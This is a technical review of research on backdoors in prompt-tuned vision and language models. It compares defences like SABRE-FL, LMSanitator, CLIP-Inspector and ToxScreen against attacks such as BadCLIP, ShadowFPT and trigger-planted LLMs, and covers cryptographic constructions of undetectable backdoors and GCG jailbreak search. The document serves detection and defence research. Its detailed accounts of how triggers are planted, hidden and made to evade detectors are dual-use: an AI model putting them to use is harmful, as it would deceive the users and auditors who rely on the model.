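Khan, Chandio and Anwar describe SABRE-FL as a filter for poisoned prompt updates, which suggests that it examines prompts. It actually examines images. Along with its prompt, each client sends the server the vectors that CLIP's image encoder computes from the client's images. The detector, a small neural network, takes one such vector of 512 numbers and labels it clean or triggered. The server then gives each client a score:

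S = (D(z₁) + … + D(zₙ)) / n

Here z₁ to zₙ are the client's image vectors, and D(z) is 1 if the detector flags z and 0 if it doesn't. The server drops the m clients with the highest scores and averages the prompts of the rest, where m is the assumed number of malicious clients.

CLIP's image encoder is frozen and the soft prompt is on the text side, so the prompt doesn't affect an image's vector. If a client sent an honest prompt and then a poisoned one with the same images, both would get the same score. SABRE-FL's detector recognises triggered images, which indicate a poisoned prompt only if clients send the vectors they trained on. Some CLIP prompts also include tokens computed from each image, and these may cluster when a trigger is present, but SABRE-FL doesn't use them.

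The researchers trained the detector on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, after adding optimised noise to some of the images. The detector then correctly classified more than 90% of image vectors on each of the five datasets in the table, none of which it had seen. Training it on flowers instead worked about as well, which suggests that the detector can handle new subject matter. However, the tests used the same kind of trigger as the training, so they provide little evidence about how well it detects other kinds.

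Khan, Chandio and Anwar also give a theoretical condition for the detector to work. Let z be the vector of a clean image and z* the vector of the same image with the trigger. They assume a consistent margin:

‖z − z*‖ > ε, for some ε > 0

SABRE-FL argues that the detector should generalise to new clients if it makes almost no errors in training and the trigger always moves an image's vector by more than some minimum distance.

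The condition is too weak to support this. Suppose each vector were a single number, four clean images were at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trigger added 1. The trigger would move every image by the same distance, but a triggered image at 3 would have the same vector as a clean image at 3. If each vector also had a second number, which was 0 for every clean image and 1 for every triggered one, a detector could separate the two groups perfectly. Detection depends on whether the trigger moves images in a direction in which clean images rarely differ, and the margin doesn't guarantee that. A low training error shows that the two groups are separable in the training data, but whether they are separable in other data has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues plotted image vectors for their own attack and found the triggered ones mostly apart from the clean ones, with some overlap.

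### How well it works

SABRE-FL had the lowest attack success rate on all five datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points compared with no defence. Some of the remaining attack success may not come from the backdoor, because the paper's definition doesn't exclude images that already belong to the target class. Even a perfect clean prompt would score about 1% on the dataset with 102 kinds of flower and about 3% on the one with 37 breeds of pet, close to SABRE-FL's 1.1% and 4.4%.

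The comparison is slightly unfair because the four other defences use only the prompts, not image vectors. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each number in the prompt before averaging, and median takes the middle value. Norm bounding shrinks large updates. FLAME groups similar clients, removes those that don't fit, shrinks the remaining updates and adds noise. FLAME still came fairly close to SABRE-FL. The poisoned prompts themselves may have looked different from honest ones trained at the same time, though the shrinking and noise could also have damaged the backdoor.

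SABRE-FL is much less reliable when clients have very different data. In the most uneven split, where a client may hold images from only a few classes, the attack on Aircraft succeeded 89.6% of the time with SABRE-FL and 81.3% without it. On Food101, the rate was still 37.3%. The ranking may be the cause, because if an honest client's unusual images score higher than an attacker's, the server drops the honest client and keeps the attacker. With more evenly spread data and 32 clients, the attack on Aircraft still succeeded 24.7% of the time.

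### Using it on one prompt from a stranger

Someone who downloads a finished prompt can't apply SABRE-FL to it, because the file contains no image vectors from the training data. They could compute vectors from their own clean images, but these would look clean even if the prompt had a backdoor. With a single prompt, there are also no other clients to rank it against.

The detector could still screen images as they arrive, as STRIP does. This might stop an attack in progress, but a flagged image would show only that somebody had tampered with it, because an optimised trigger moves CLIP's image vector whether or not the prompt has a backdoor.

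Zhang and colleagues tried methods that work on a finished prompt. Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion, scored all four prompted models it examined below its threshold for suspicion. STRIP had caught nearly all of BadVisualPrompt's triggered images when the attack was strong, but here its scores for clean and triggered images largely overlapped. STRIP therefore doesn't work against every strong attack on a prompt.

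Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could remove the backdoor with CLP, a pruning method that deletes neurons that seem unusually sensitive to the input. As they pruned more heavily, clean accuracy and attack success stayed high for a while and then collapsed together. They conclude that the neurons for normal and malicious behaviour are strongly entangled.

This is weak evidence that the backdoor isn't separable within the prompt. A soft prompt has no neurons, so CLP must have pruned the frozen model. The attacker hadn't trained any of that model's neurons to respond to the trigger, so the backdoor presumably relied on the ones that CLIP uses for any image. Deleting them would damage both the backdoor and normal performance, even if the backdoor occupied a single prompt token.

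### LMSanitator and the poisoned frozen model

LMSanitator is for users who train their own prompt honestly but get the frozen model from a stranger. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, consider an attacker who doesn't know what the model will be used for. Such an attacker can't make "cf" mean "positive", because the eventual user may be sorting spam or news. Instead, the attacker changes the model's weights so that every text with the trigger produces nearly the same output vector v:

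f(x ⊕ Δ) ≈ v, for every text x

The user's prompt and output layer will assign v to some class, so every text containing the trigger will get that class. The attacker can't choose the class in advance, so they usually plant several triggers with very different vectors, hoping that at least one maps to a useful class. Retraining the model on a lot of clean data gradually erases such a backdoor, but prompt tuning doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor survives.

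Searching for the trigger word itself works badly here. PICCOLO, then the leading method of trigger inversion for text, found no true trigger in any of 12 poisoned models. LMSanitator looks for v instead, in four steps:

1. Take ordinary sentences and insert seven trainable vectors at a random position in each. These vectors are, in effect, a soft prompt.
2. Adjust them by gradient descent so that the model's output moves far from its normal value for each sentence, while the outputs for different sentences become more alike.
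3. Record the output if the search succeeds. Then start again from new values, with a penalty for finding the same vector twice.
4. Discard any result that required inserted vectors outside the range of real word embeddings, or whose outputs still vary too much between sentences.

If any result survives, LMSanitator reports a backdoor. The user needs about 2,000 plain sentences, with no labels and no knowledge of the trigger.

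A user who wants to keep the model anyway can run a longer search and then monitor the model's outputs. The monitor counts the positions at which an output has the same sign as a recovered vector. With 768 numbers, two unrelated vectors would agree at about 384 positions. Triggered texts usually match more than 90% of the signs and clean texts fewer than 70%, so the monitor flags any text that matches more than 80% (at least 615 positions). It then deletes words from the text, one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears, and the model classifies what is left.

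Wei and colleagues tested the detector on 960 models, half of them backdoored, and it classified 92.8% correctly. Their results by model add up to false alarms on 29 of the 480 clean models and misses on 40 of the 480 backdoored ones. Most of the misses were on RoBERTa-Large, where the search often failed to find a vector. In a separate test with longer searches, the detector found 239 of the 252 vectors planted in 42 models. It also found 11 of 12 in two poisoned models that other researchers had posted on Hugging Face.

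Monitoring cut the attack success rate to below 1% in 40 of 72 combinations of attack, model and task, and to below 5% in 50. These figures somewhat overstate how well the full method works, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor every planted vector, including those the search had missed. An attacker can weaken the search by making triggered outputs more varied, but in the paper's tests this made the attack much less reliable.

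### Why a poisoned prompt may leave no fixed vector

Someone who poisons a soft prompt knows the task, so they don't need a fixed output vector. In Du and colleagues' attack on film reviews, BERT's output vector h at the blank only has to give "great" a higher score than "terrible", which depends on a single dot product. This restricts h along one direction and leaves it free in the other 767, so two triggered reviews could produce very different vectors and both count as positive. The attacker in LMSanitator's scenario doesn't know which direction will matter, so they have to fix all 768 numbers.

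Running LMSanitator on the frozen model alone would also be pointless here, because the model is clean. The auditor would have to attach the suspect prompt first, then search for inserted vectors that make the combined system behave oddly. This search would probably raise false alarms, because a vector equivalent to "a superb film" could also push many reviews towards similar outputs.

Some poisoned prompts might still produce a nearly fixed vector by accident. When the trigger appears, TrojFSP's poisoned token pulls a layer's output towards the same value vector, whatever the text. If the effect persists through the later layers, a search with the prompt attached might find it. Wei and colleagues didn't test this. They excluded prompt backdoors, partly because they think users can easily train their own prompts and don't need to download them.

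### Deciding whether the prompt or the model is at fault

If an auditor finds a phrase or pattern that sends nearly every input to one class, something is wrong with the prompt and model together, but the auditor still doesn't know which of them to replace. Discarding the prompt removes a PPT backdoor but not the kind that LMSanitator looks for, which is in the model.

The auditor can find out by swapping the parts one at a time. They train a trusted prompt for the same task on the supplied model and test whether the trigger still works. They also run the suspect prompt on a copy of the model from its original publisher and repeat the test. The trigger works if its attack success rate is well above that of a trusted prompt on ordinary inputs.

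| Trusted prompt on supplied model | Suspect prompt on original model | Likely location of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fails | Trigger works | The prompt |
| Trigger works | Trigger fails | The supplied model |
| Trigger fails | Trigger fails | The combination of the two |
| Trigger works | Trigger works | Both separately, or neither, if the trigger fools even a clean model |

BadPrompt can produce the third outcome because its attacker trains the prompt and the weights together. In the last case, the auditor should also try the trusted prompt on the original model. If the trigger still works, it exploits a weakness the original model already had. If the supplied model's files are identical to the original's, the auditor needs only the trusted prompt.

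Testing a model without a prompt isn't enough, because a backdoor like that of BadBone, a 2026 attack on image models, stays inactive until the user trains a prompt. When Yang and colleagues gave triggered images to a poisoned model without a prompt, it assigned 0.10% of them to the target class, the same as a clean model. With a prompt trained for CIFAR10, a poisoned ResNet50 assigned 98.7% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 12.4% for a clean ResNet50.

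The user trains that prompt honestly, so inspecting it would reveal nothing wrong. A clean-looking prompt therefore doesn't show that the whole system is safe. The trusted prompt needn't have the same shape as the suspect one, because the attack also worked with a square patch instead of a border. It should be for the same task, though, because BadBone's attacker prepares the model for a particular task.

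Another attack, *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), makes blame harder to assign because it uses the frozen model without altering it. One malicious client among 20 optimises an image patch against the ordinary public version of CLIP, so that the patch moves any picture towards the target class. The client then trains the shared prompt to respond to the patch. The table gives average attack success rates on Caltech-101 over nine ways of combining the clients' prompts.

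| Patch | Prompt | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Poisoned | 21.3 |
| Optimised | Honest | 49.8 |
| Optimised | Poisoned | 90.4 |

Most of the nine rules, including FLAME, were designed to resist malicious clients. When the attacker could use extra public images, the attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time under every rule, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of prompt. In a plot of the clients' prompts, the malicious prompt lay close to the average honest one. Zhai and colleagues cite SABRE-FL but didn't test it. SABRE-FL might detect the patch, which moves image vectors a long way, but its detector was trained on faint noise rather than patches.

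An auditor who tried this patch with a trusted prompt would see it work about half the time, and might wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the model's weights. Comparing the success rates for the trusted and poisoned prompts shows that the poisoned prompt adds about 41 percentage points, and the rest comes from the patch and a clean model. Replacing the poisoned prompt would remove those 41 points, but the patch would still work on about half of all images.

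## CLIP-Inspector: reconstructing an image trigger

An auditor who has neither the trigger nor other prompts for comparison can still use trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation. Images suit this search because an optimiser can change each pixel by a tiny amount, which it can't do with words. CLIP-Inspector, a 2026 method, uses trigger inversion to look for backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP models, including backdoors that leave CLIP itself unchanged.

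### A prompt that changes with the image

CLIP compares the vector f(x) from its image encoder with the vector wᵢ that its text encoder gives for each class i. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The probability of class i is

p(i | x) = e^(sim(f(x), wᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(f(x), wⱼ)/τ)

where τ is a small number that CLIP learned in training. Because τ is small, minor differences in similarity matter a lot. If τ is 0.01 and there are only two classes, a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat" gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. An attacker can therefore change the answer by moving the image vector or the text vectors only slightly.

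An ordinary soft prompt puts the same learned vectors before every class name, so the text vectors are the same for every image. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, found that such prompts overfit to their training classes. Across 11 datasets, CLIP with a learned prompt of this kind correctly classified an average of 82.7% of images from the training classes but only 63.2% from other classes in the same dataset. CLIP with handwritten descriptions averaged 74.2% on those other classes.

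Their alternative, CoCoOp, adds a meta-network, a small trained network that maps the image vector to a shift π(x). For image x, prompt token vₘ becomes vₘ + π(x), so every image gets its own prompt. Accuracy rose to 71.7% on the other classes and fell to 80.5% on the training classes.

The usual setup has four prompt tokens of 512 numbers each. The meta-network reduces the image vector from 512 numbers to 32, sets the negative ones to zero and expands the result to 512 again. The tokens and the meta-network together have about 35,000 parameters, nearly all in the meta-network, so an auditor who examined only the four tokens would miss most of what the provider trained.

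### How BadCLIP uses the meta-network

*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trained a backdoor into the meta-network while both of CLIP's encoders stayed frozen. The trigger is a noise pattern over the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. The attacker optimises the pattern and the meta-network together, using 16 images per class.

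The attack success rate averaged 99.5% on the training classes and 99.0% on other classes. Clean accuracy on the training classes was 79.6%, about a percentage point lower than with an ordinary CoCoOp prompt. A backdoor trained on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, also worked on at least 99.7% of triggered images in each of ten other datasets, so the attacker doesn't need the customer's data.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) plots the image vectors and meta-network outputs inside such a model. The image vectors of clean and triggered images largely overlap, but the meta-network's outputs for triggered images form one tight cluster. These outputs change the text vectors, moving the target class's description towards the image.

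The overlap can't be complete, because the meta-network's only input is the image vector. The trigger must move that vector in a direction the meta-network has learned to amplify. Suppose clean images have values between −0.01 and 0.01 along one direction, and the trigger adds 0.05. A unit that subtracts 0.02, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by 100 would output 0 for every clean image and between 2 and 4 for every triggered one. Such a small shift could easily be invisible in a two-dimensional plot of 512-number vectors.

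Bai and colleagues also tried the attack with a fixed prompt. It succeeded on 95.3% of triggered images from the training classes, but only 2.2% of those from other classes. An ordinary soft prompt can therefore hold this kind of backdoor, but the meta-network makes it work far more widely.

Detectors that examine CLIP's encoders don't work here because both encoders are identical to the public originals. Some of these detectors check whether the image encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same vector. In BadCLIP, the image encoder still gives triggered images of different classes clearly different vectors, and only the meta-network's outputs become nearly identical.

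Methods that look for a small patch have a different problem, since BadCLIP's noise covers the whole image. When Bai and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, the backdoored model scored about as low as a clean one. CLP, the pruning method that also failed against BadPromptFL, could not remove the backdoor without greatly reducing clean accuracy.

### How CLIP-Inspector searches for a trigger

CLIP-Inspector needs the delivered model, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of them. It has four steps:

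1. For each class c, start with random noise δ that changes no colour value by more than 4 out of 255.
2. Adjust δ by gradient descent so that adding it to the images makes the model favour class c. This takes 32 small steps, and after each one the method cuts any value that exceeds the limit back to it.
3. Add the finished δ to other images and measure how often the model answers c.
4. Score each class on how well its δ worked and how easily the search found it. Flag the model if one class stands out.

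In step 2, the search tries to maximise the average margin

s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ), taken over all classes k other than c

where s_k is the image's similarity to the description of class k. If an image has similarity 0.20 with "bus" and its best other match is "car" at 0.25, the margin for "bus" is −0.05. A perturbation that changes these to 0.31 and 0.24 raises the margin to 0.07, and the model answers "bus". The loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so a low loss means an easy search.

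On BadCLIP models for four datasets, triggers reconstructed with this objective sent 91.1% of images to the target class. The standard classification loss gave 81.5%, and simply raising the similarity to the target gave 77.7%. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the margin works better because it concentrates on the rival class that matters most for each image.

Triggers reconstructed from unrelated images worked almost as well as those reconstructed from the task's own images (95.3% of the time against 98.6%, over ten datasets). The number of images matters more, since the rate fell to 60% with only 100 images.

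### Turning the results into a verdict

For each class, the method computes a z-score for the trigger's success rate: the class's rate minus the average over all classes, divided by the standard deviation. It does the same for the loss, and combines the two:

S(c) = z_success(c) − z_loss(c)

It then converts the S values into z-scores in the same way, and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

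The table gives invented results for two models with six classes.

| Class | Model A, success (%) | Model A, loss | Model B, success (%) | Model B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 92 | −10 | 8 | 2 |
| Car | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cat | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Boat | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Tree | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

In model A, the success rates average 18% with a standard deviation of 33.1, so "bus" has a z-score of (92 − 18)/33.1 = 2.24. Its z-score for loss is −2.22, so S = 4.46. The six S values average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.00, so the final score is 2.23 and the method flags the model.

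The method also flags Model B, even though the model looks clean because the best trigger fails on 92% of images. It is flagged because "bus" still stands out from the other classes, with z-scores of 2.09 for success and −2.09 for loss, and a final score of 2.09.

The final score measures how unusual a class is within its own model, not how well its trigger works. More classes make it easier to distinguish a real backdoor from a class that is only slightly unusual. The highest possible score for n classes is √(n − 1), which is 2.24 for six classes and 7 for fifty.

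### The test on 50 models

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues trained one clean CoCoOp model and four backdoored ones. The attacks were BadCLIP and three older methods they adapted to prompt tuning. Of these three, Blended adds visible noise, SIBA faintly changes about 3% of the pixels, and WaNet slightly warps the picture.

CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of the 50 models correctly (94%), catching 38 of the 40 backdoored models and passing nine of the ten clean ones. The baseline is high, since calling every model backdoored would score 80%. CLIP-Inspector's class-by-class results imply that it also named the right target class for 37 of the 38 backdoored models it caught. With only ten clean models, one false alarm is compatible with a true rate of false alarms anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

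CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973, against 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, an inversion method that looks for triggers with few changed pixels. Jindal and colleagues adapted both of these methods themselves, but the gap makes sense because neither method limits how much it can change a pixel. On the Caltech-101 dataset, Neural Cleanse found triggers that worked more than 99% of the time for every class, whether or not the model had a backdoor. A limit of 4 out of 255 makes the search much harder for ordinary classes but leaves it easy for a backdoored one.

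The reconstructed trigger need not resemble the attacker's. Blended changes some colour values by at least 40 out of 255, ten times the limit, and WaNet moves pixels instead of adding noise. CLIP-Inspector still detected all ten Blended models and nine of the ten WaNet models. For SIBA on Caltech-101, the reconstructed trigger worked on 92.7% of images and the attacker's on 63.5%, though the two were tested on different images. Backdoors apparently respond to a range of patterns, which makes detection easier because an auditor needs to find only one.

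### Why the threshold needs calibration

Suppose the 50 class scores of a clean model follow a normal distribution. The chance that any one of them exceeds 2 is 2.3%, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.977⁵⁰ ≈ 0.68

About two thirds of clean models would trigger a false alarm. Allowing for the three datasets with fewer than 50 classes, we would expect about six false alarms among the ten clean models, but there was only one.

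The scores may not be normally distributed, or the researchers may have applied another rule. In one experiment in the supplement, they treat a score as invalid if the reconstructed trigger works on fewer than half of the images. That rule would clear model B in the example and most clean models, but it isn't part of the published procedure. The supplement lists scores as high as 13.3, though a z-score over 50 classes can't exceed 7. These are presumably S values before the final conversion, and a threshold of 2 would be even more lenient for them.

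An auditor who follows the published steps could therefore get many more false alarms than the paper did. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of about 3.1 would reduce false alarms to 5% of clean models with 50 classes. The threshold should also rise with the number of classes. For datasets with more than 50 classes, the researchers tested a sample of 50 that always included the true target. An auditor who doesn't know the target would have to scan all thousand ImageNet classes, and nearly every clean model would have at least one class that scores above 2.

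Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a small collection of clean and poisoned models if one is available. The auditor would have to train these models for a comparable task, which removes part of the method's advantage over a trained classifier like the one for visual prompts. A scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour on one high-end GPU.

### Where the method fails

The false alarm was on a clean aircraft classifier. The two misses were a WaNet backdoor in a texture classifier and a BadCLIP backdoor in a classifier for EuroSAT's satellite images. Clean models for these three datasets were only 32% to 50% accurate on classes outside their training data, the lowest figures among the ten datasets. Jindal and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is harder to detect when the model can barely separate the classes.

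They argue that this miss matters little because nobody would backdoor such a weak model. But the clean EuroSAT model was right on 91% of images from the classes it was trained for, so a customer could well want it. EuroSAT also has only ten classes, which limits the final score to 3 and leaves little room above the threshold. This may explain the miss better than the difficulty of the task does. Fine-grained classes alone don't defeat the method, since it made no mistakes on the datasets of flower species and pet breeds.

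The method is also untested on semantic triggers, where the backdoor responds to something the picture shows. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² Attack*, had already used concepts such as water as triggers in CLIP classifiers whose weights they retrained, although Jindal and colleagues write that nobody had demonstrated such an attack on CLIP. It is unclear whether faint noise could imitate the effect of such a concept on the image vector.

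CLIP-Inspector still found eight of ten backdoors, by the researchers' count, when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to resist it. The attack also became much less reliable with this training.

### Repairing the model with the reconstructed trigger

An auditor with some labelled images from the task can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the prompt. They add the trigger to the images, keep the correct labels and train the prompt a little further. The model then learns to ignore the trigger.

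Jindal and colleagues tested this repair against five attacks, including the one designed to resist detection, on all ten datasets. The mean attack success rate fell from 84.37% to 6.10%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 80.61% to 80.82%. They measured success with the attacker's original trigger, so the repair did more than cancel the pattern the auditor had found.

They also compared it with training on other images.

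| Images used for the repair | Attack success rate afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.6 |
| Images with random noise | 52.7 |
| Images with a trigger reconstructed for the wrong class | 47.0 |
| Images with a trigger reconstructed for the suspect class | 6.1 |

The comparison shows that the repair depends on finding the right class. Further training on clean images cut the success rate of SIBA, already the least reliable of the standard attacks, from 66.3% to 8.3%, but left BadCLIP's at 85.2%.

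A real auditor, who lacks the original trigger, could rerun CLIP-Inspector on the repaired model, but the experiments don't show how often a second scan would reveal a failed repair. If the prompt had several backdoors with different target classes, the auditor would presumably have to find and repair each one.

### A behaviour, not a location

CLIP-Inspector shows that a small change to an image can control the model's answer, but it doesn't identify which numbers in the prompt are responsible. It also works when the backdoor is outside the prompt. Jindal and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder to contain backdoors, without using a meta-network, and the same search identified the target class for each of three trigger patterns.

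If the encoders match the public originals, the backdoor is in the prompt tokens and the meta-network. The successful repair suggests that retraining can remove the backdoor from these parts while preserving their normal function. This meets only half of the definition of separable, because the repair retrains the prompt without identifying which part carries the backdoor.

An auditor could use the reconstructed trigger to look for that part. They could pass images through the meta-network with and without the trigger and calculate the average change in its output. If the change always has nearly the same direction, they could remove that direction from every output and measure clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate again. A cruder test would replace π(x) with its average over clean images, so that the trigger could no longer affect the text. The trigger would still change the image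 vector, so this might weaken the backdoor without removing it. None of these experiments appears in the BadCLIP or CLIP-Inspector papers.

### Prompt-tuned object detectors

Backdoors can also cause errors in models that locate objects. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) attacked Grounding DINO and GLIP, which draw boxes around whatever objects the user names in text. They kept the detector frozen and added learned vectors in its image encoder, four prompt tokens before each class name, and a meta-network like CoCoOp's. The trigger is a patch in the middle of an object, one tenth as wide and one tenth as tall as the object.

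With "bus" as the target class, Grounding DINO labeled 79% of the other vehicles as buses when they carried the patch. On five other datasets, the attack success rate was between 75% and 100%. The 100% figure is weak evidence because the paper's 2025 preprint lists only five validation images for that dataset.

In a second attack, the patch makes the detector overlook an object. On the vehicle images, the attack cut the detector's average precision for buses from 83.5 to 6.8. Average precision is a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false detections.

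Raj and Arora also trained versions of the first attack with only part of the prompt. On the vehicle images, training only the image-side vectors gave a success rate of 64%, while training only the text tokens and meta-network gave 8%. The image side seems to matter more for this backdoor, unlike in BadCLIP, where the text side was enough. But each version was trained separately, so the results don't show what would happen if an auditor deleted one side of a finished prompt.

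The three defences tested all act on the inputs while the detector is in use. The table gives results for two of them on the vehicle images, with precision averaged over all classes.

| Defence | Precision, clean images | Precision, triggered images | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 15.1 | 79 |
| Blank out a random 50% of each image | 43.9 | 9.4 | 63 |
| Write "Buses" for "Bus" | 64.0 | 24.3 | 71 |
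| Write "Omnibus" for "Bus" | 63.5 | 30.3 | 49 |
| Write "A Bus" for "Bus" | 62.9 | 29.4 | 4 |

PAD, which is designed to find and mask suspicious patches, often covered parts of the real object instead. In a separate test, PAD raised the success rate from 48% to 50%.

Adding the word "A" almost eliminated cases where the detector reported other vehicles as buses. Raj and Arora suspect that the prompt overfitted to the exact word "Bus", and expect that an attacker could fix this. The rewording helps less than the 4% suggests, because the patch still reduced precision from 62.9 to 29.4. The detector presumably missed many vehicles or gave them other wrong labels.

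A user could run each image with both wordings and treat a large difference between the results as a warning, but Raj and Arora didn't test this or any method that inspects the delivered model. CLIP-Inspector's search would need changes for this task, especially for the second attack, where the trigger makes objects disappear instead of assigning them to a class.

### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

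If a search for a trigger finds nothing, the model may be clean or the search may have been too weak. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, no practical search can succeed. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems computers can't solve in a reasonable time.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. The attacker adds a circuit to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. Finding a trigger would require forging a signature, which is infeasible even for an auditor who can read all the model's weights. The auditor might still notice the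 circuit, because the construction does not hide it.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the usual one. The proofs cover two simple types of network with a single hidden layer.

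Neither result covers soft prompts. The signature construction adds a circuit to the model, while a prompt leaves the frozen model unchanged. The other construction needs the attacker's random numbers to stay as drawn, but prompt tuning changes the prompt's starting values by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoors could survive that kind of training. A meta-network is closer to their setting, because the provider supplies a network as well as vectors, but the proofs don't address that case either. A good enough search might find every backdoor in a soft prompt, but nobody has proved that.

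A more recent theorem, from Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), limits what attackers can hide when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. The attacker's training procedure must use labelled examples to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. This doesn't help someone auditing an unknown prompt, who has no triggered examples. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and Kaneko's experiments used language models without soft prompts.

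A backdoor can sometimes be removed even when it can't be detected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The program never receives x and y together, so an attacker can't rely on that pair to cause an error. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

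The user doesn't need to know whether the program has a backdoor. But the proofs require the correct answers to lie close to a simple mathematical function, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and there is no reason to think the correct labels for photographs or film reviews do.

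## ToxScreen: searching for trigger words in language models

CLIP-Inspector's search relies on tiny changes to pixels, but a word like "cf" can't be changed gradually into another word. An alternative is to try every word and see which ones control the answer. Researchers have done this with some success on language models with poisoned weights, and an auditor could do the same with a suspect soft prompt.

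### Why words are hard to search

An optimiser can calculate how moving a word's embedding slightly in some direction would change the model's answer. Following that gradient usually leads to a vector that matches no word. Suppose "cf" has the embedding (3, 0), "plot" has (0, 3), and the optimiser stops at (1.4, 1.6). The nearest word is "plot", which may have no effect on the answer.

Accepting vectors that match no word causes a different problem. The inserted vectors are then a soft prompt, and training can produce a soft prompt that forces the answer "positive" even on a clean model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes DBS, a method that tries to avoid this by searching over weighted mixtures of real words and sharpening the weights until one word dominates.

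Some real words also influence the answer legitimately. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review may well turn the answer positive, and a classifier without a backdoor should respond to that word. A search that looks only for influential words will find hundreds like it.

### The ToxScreen scan

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models to test whether a defender can recover the trigger. They started from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the attack, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a strongly negative tone, or disparage one named person. Many of the models use the single token "pls" as their trigger, and others use phrases, names or a style of writing.

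The scan tests about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens plus the planted trigger. It inserts each candidate into about 150 prompts kept out of training and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. One scan therefore takes about 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million model runs. For most objectives, the model has to write an answer in each run, and a second program has to judge it.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. It would rank first by chance about once in 24,000 scans. Some of the failures are weak evidence against the scan, because the backdoor itself barely worked. For example, the best negative-tone backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the largest.

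A high rank isn't always informative either. On one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label. In two other cases, so many tokens worked that the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the scan recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, because the trigger also has to work clearly better than ordinary tokens.

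The test gives the defender a lot of help. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and where the trigger goes in the text, and the pool always contains the trigger. Qwen3, one of the model families tested, has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 tokens would miss a single-token trigger about five times in six. Scanning the whole vocabulary would take at least 22.5 million runs, and trying a second position would double that.

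### Why optimisation found other phrases

Hughes and colleagues also tried GCG, a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. GCG uses gradients to suggest word replacements, then tests them as real text. They used it to adjust a five-token ending for up to 300 rounds, trying to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". In a variant, they also tried to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal.

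The paper reports that three such methods never recovered a planted trigger, though it describes only two and gives no figures for them. The methods found generic jailbreaks instead. This makes sense because the objective rewards any text that produces the behaviour, and a model has many weaknesses that nobody planted. An auditor who found one of these jailbreaks could wrongly conclude that the model had a backdoor.

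To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal signal depends on the weights in its last layers. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence more than jailbreak-like tokens did, so filtering candidates by this measure removed most of the false ones. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 in its methods but uses 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance. It is also unclear whether the filter would work for a soft prompt, because the attacker leaves the model's weights frozen.

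### Setting aside naturally suggestive words

A trigger may also be a phrase. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds phrases one token at a time. It scores every single token, keeps the best 20, tries adding every other token to each of those, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 30,000, searching for a three-token phrase this way takes about 3 million candidates per target class instead of 27 trillion. The search works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own.

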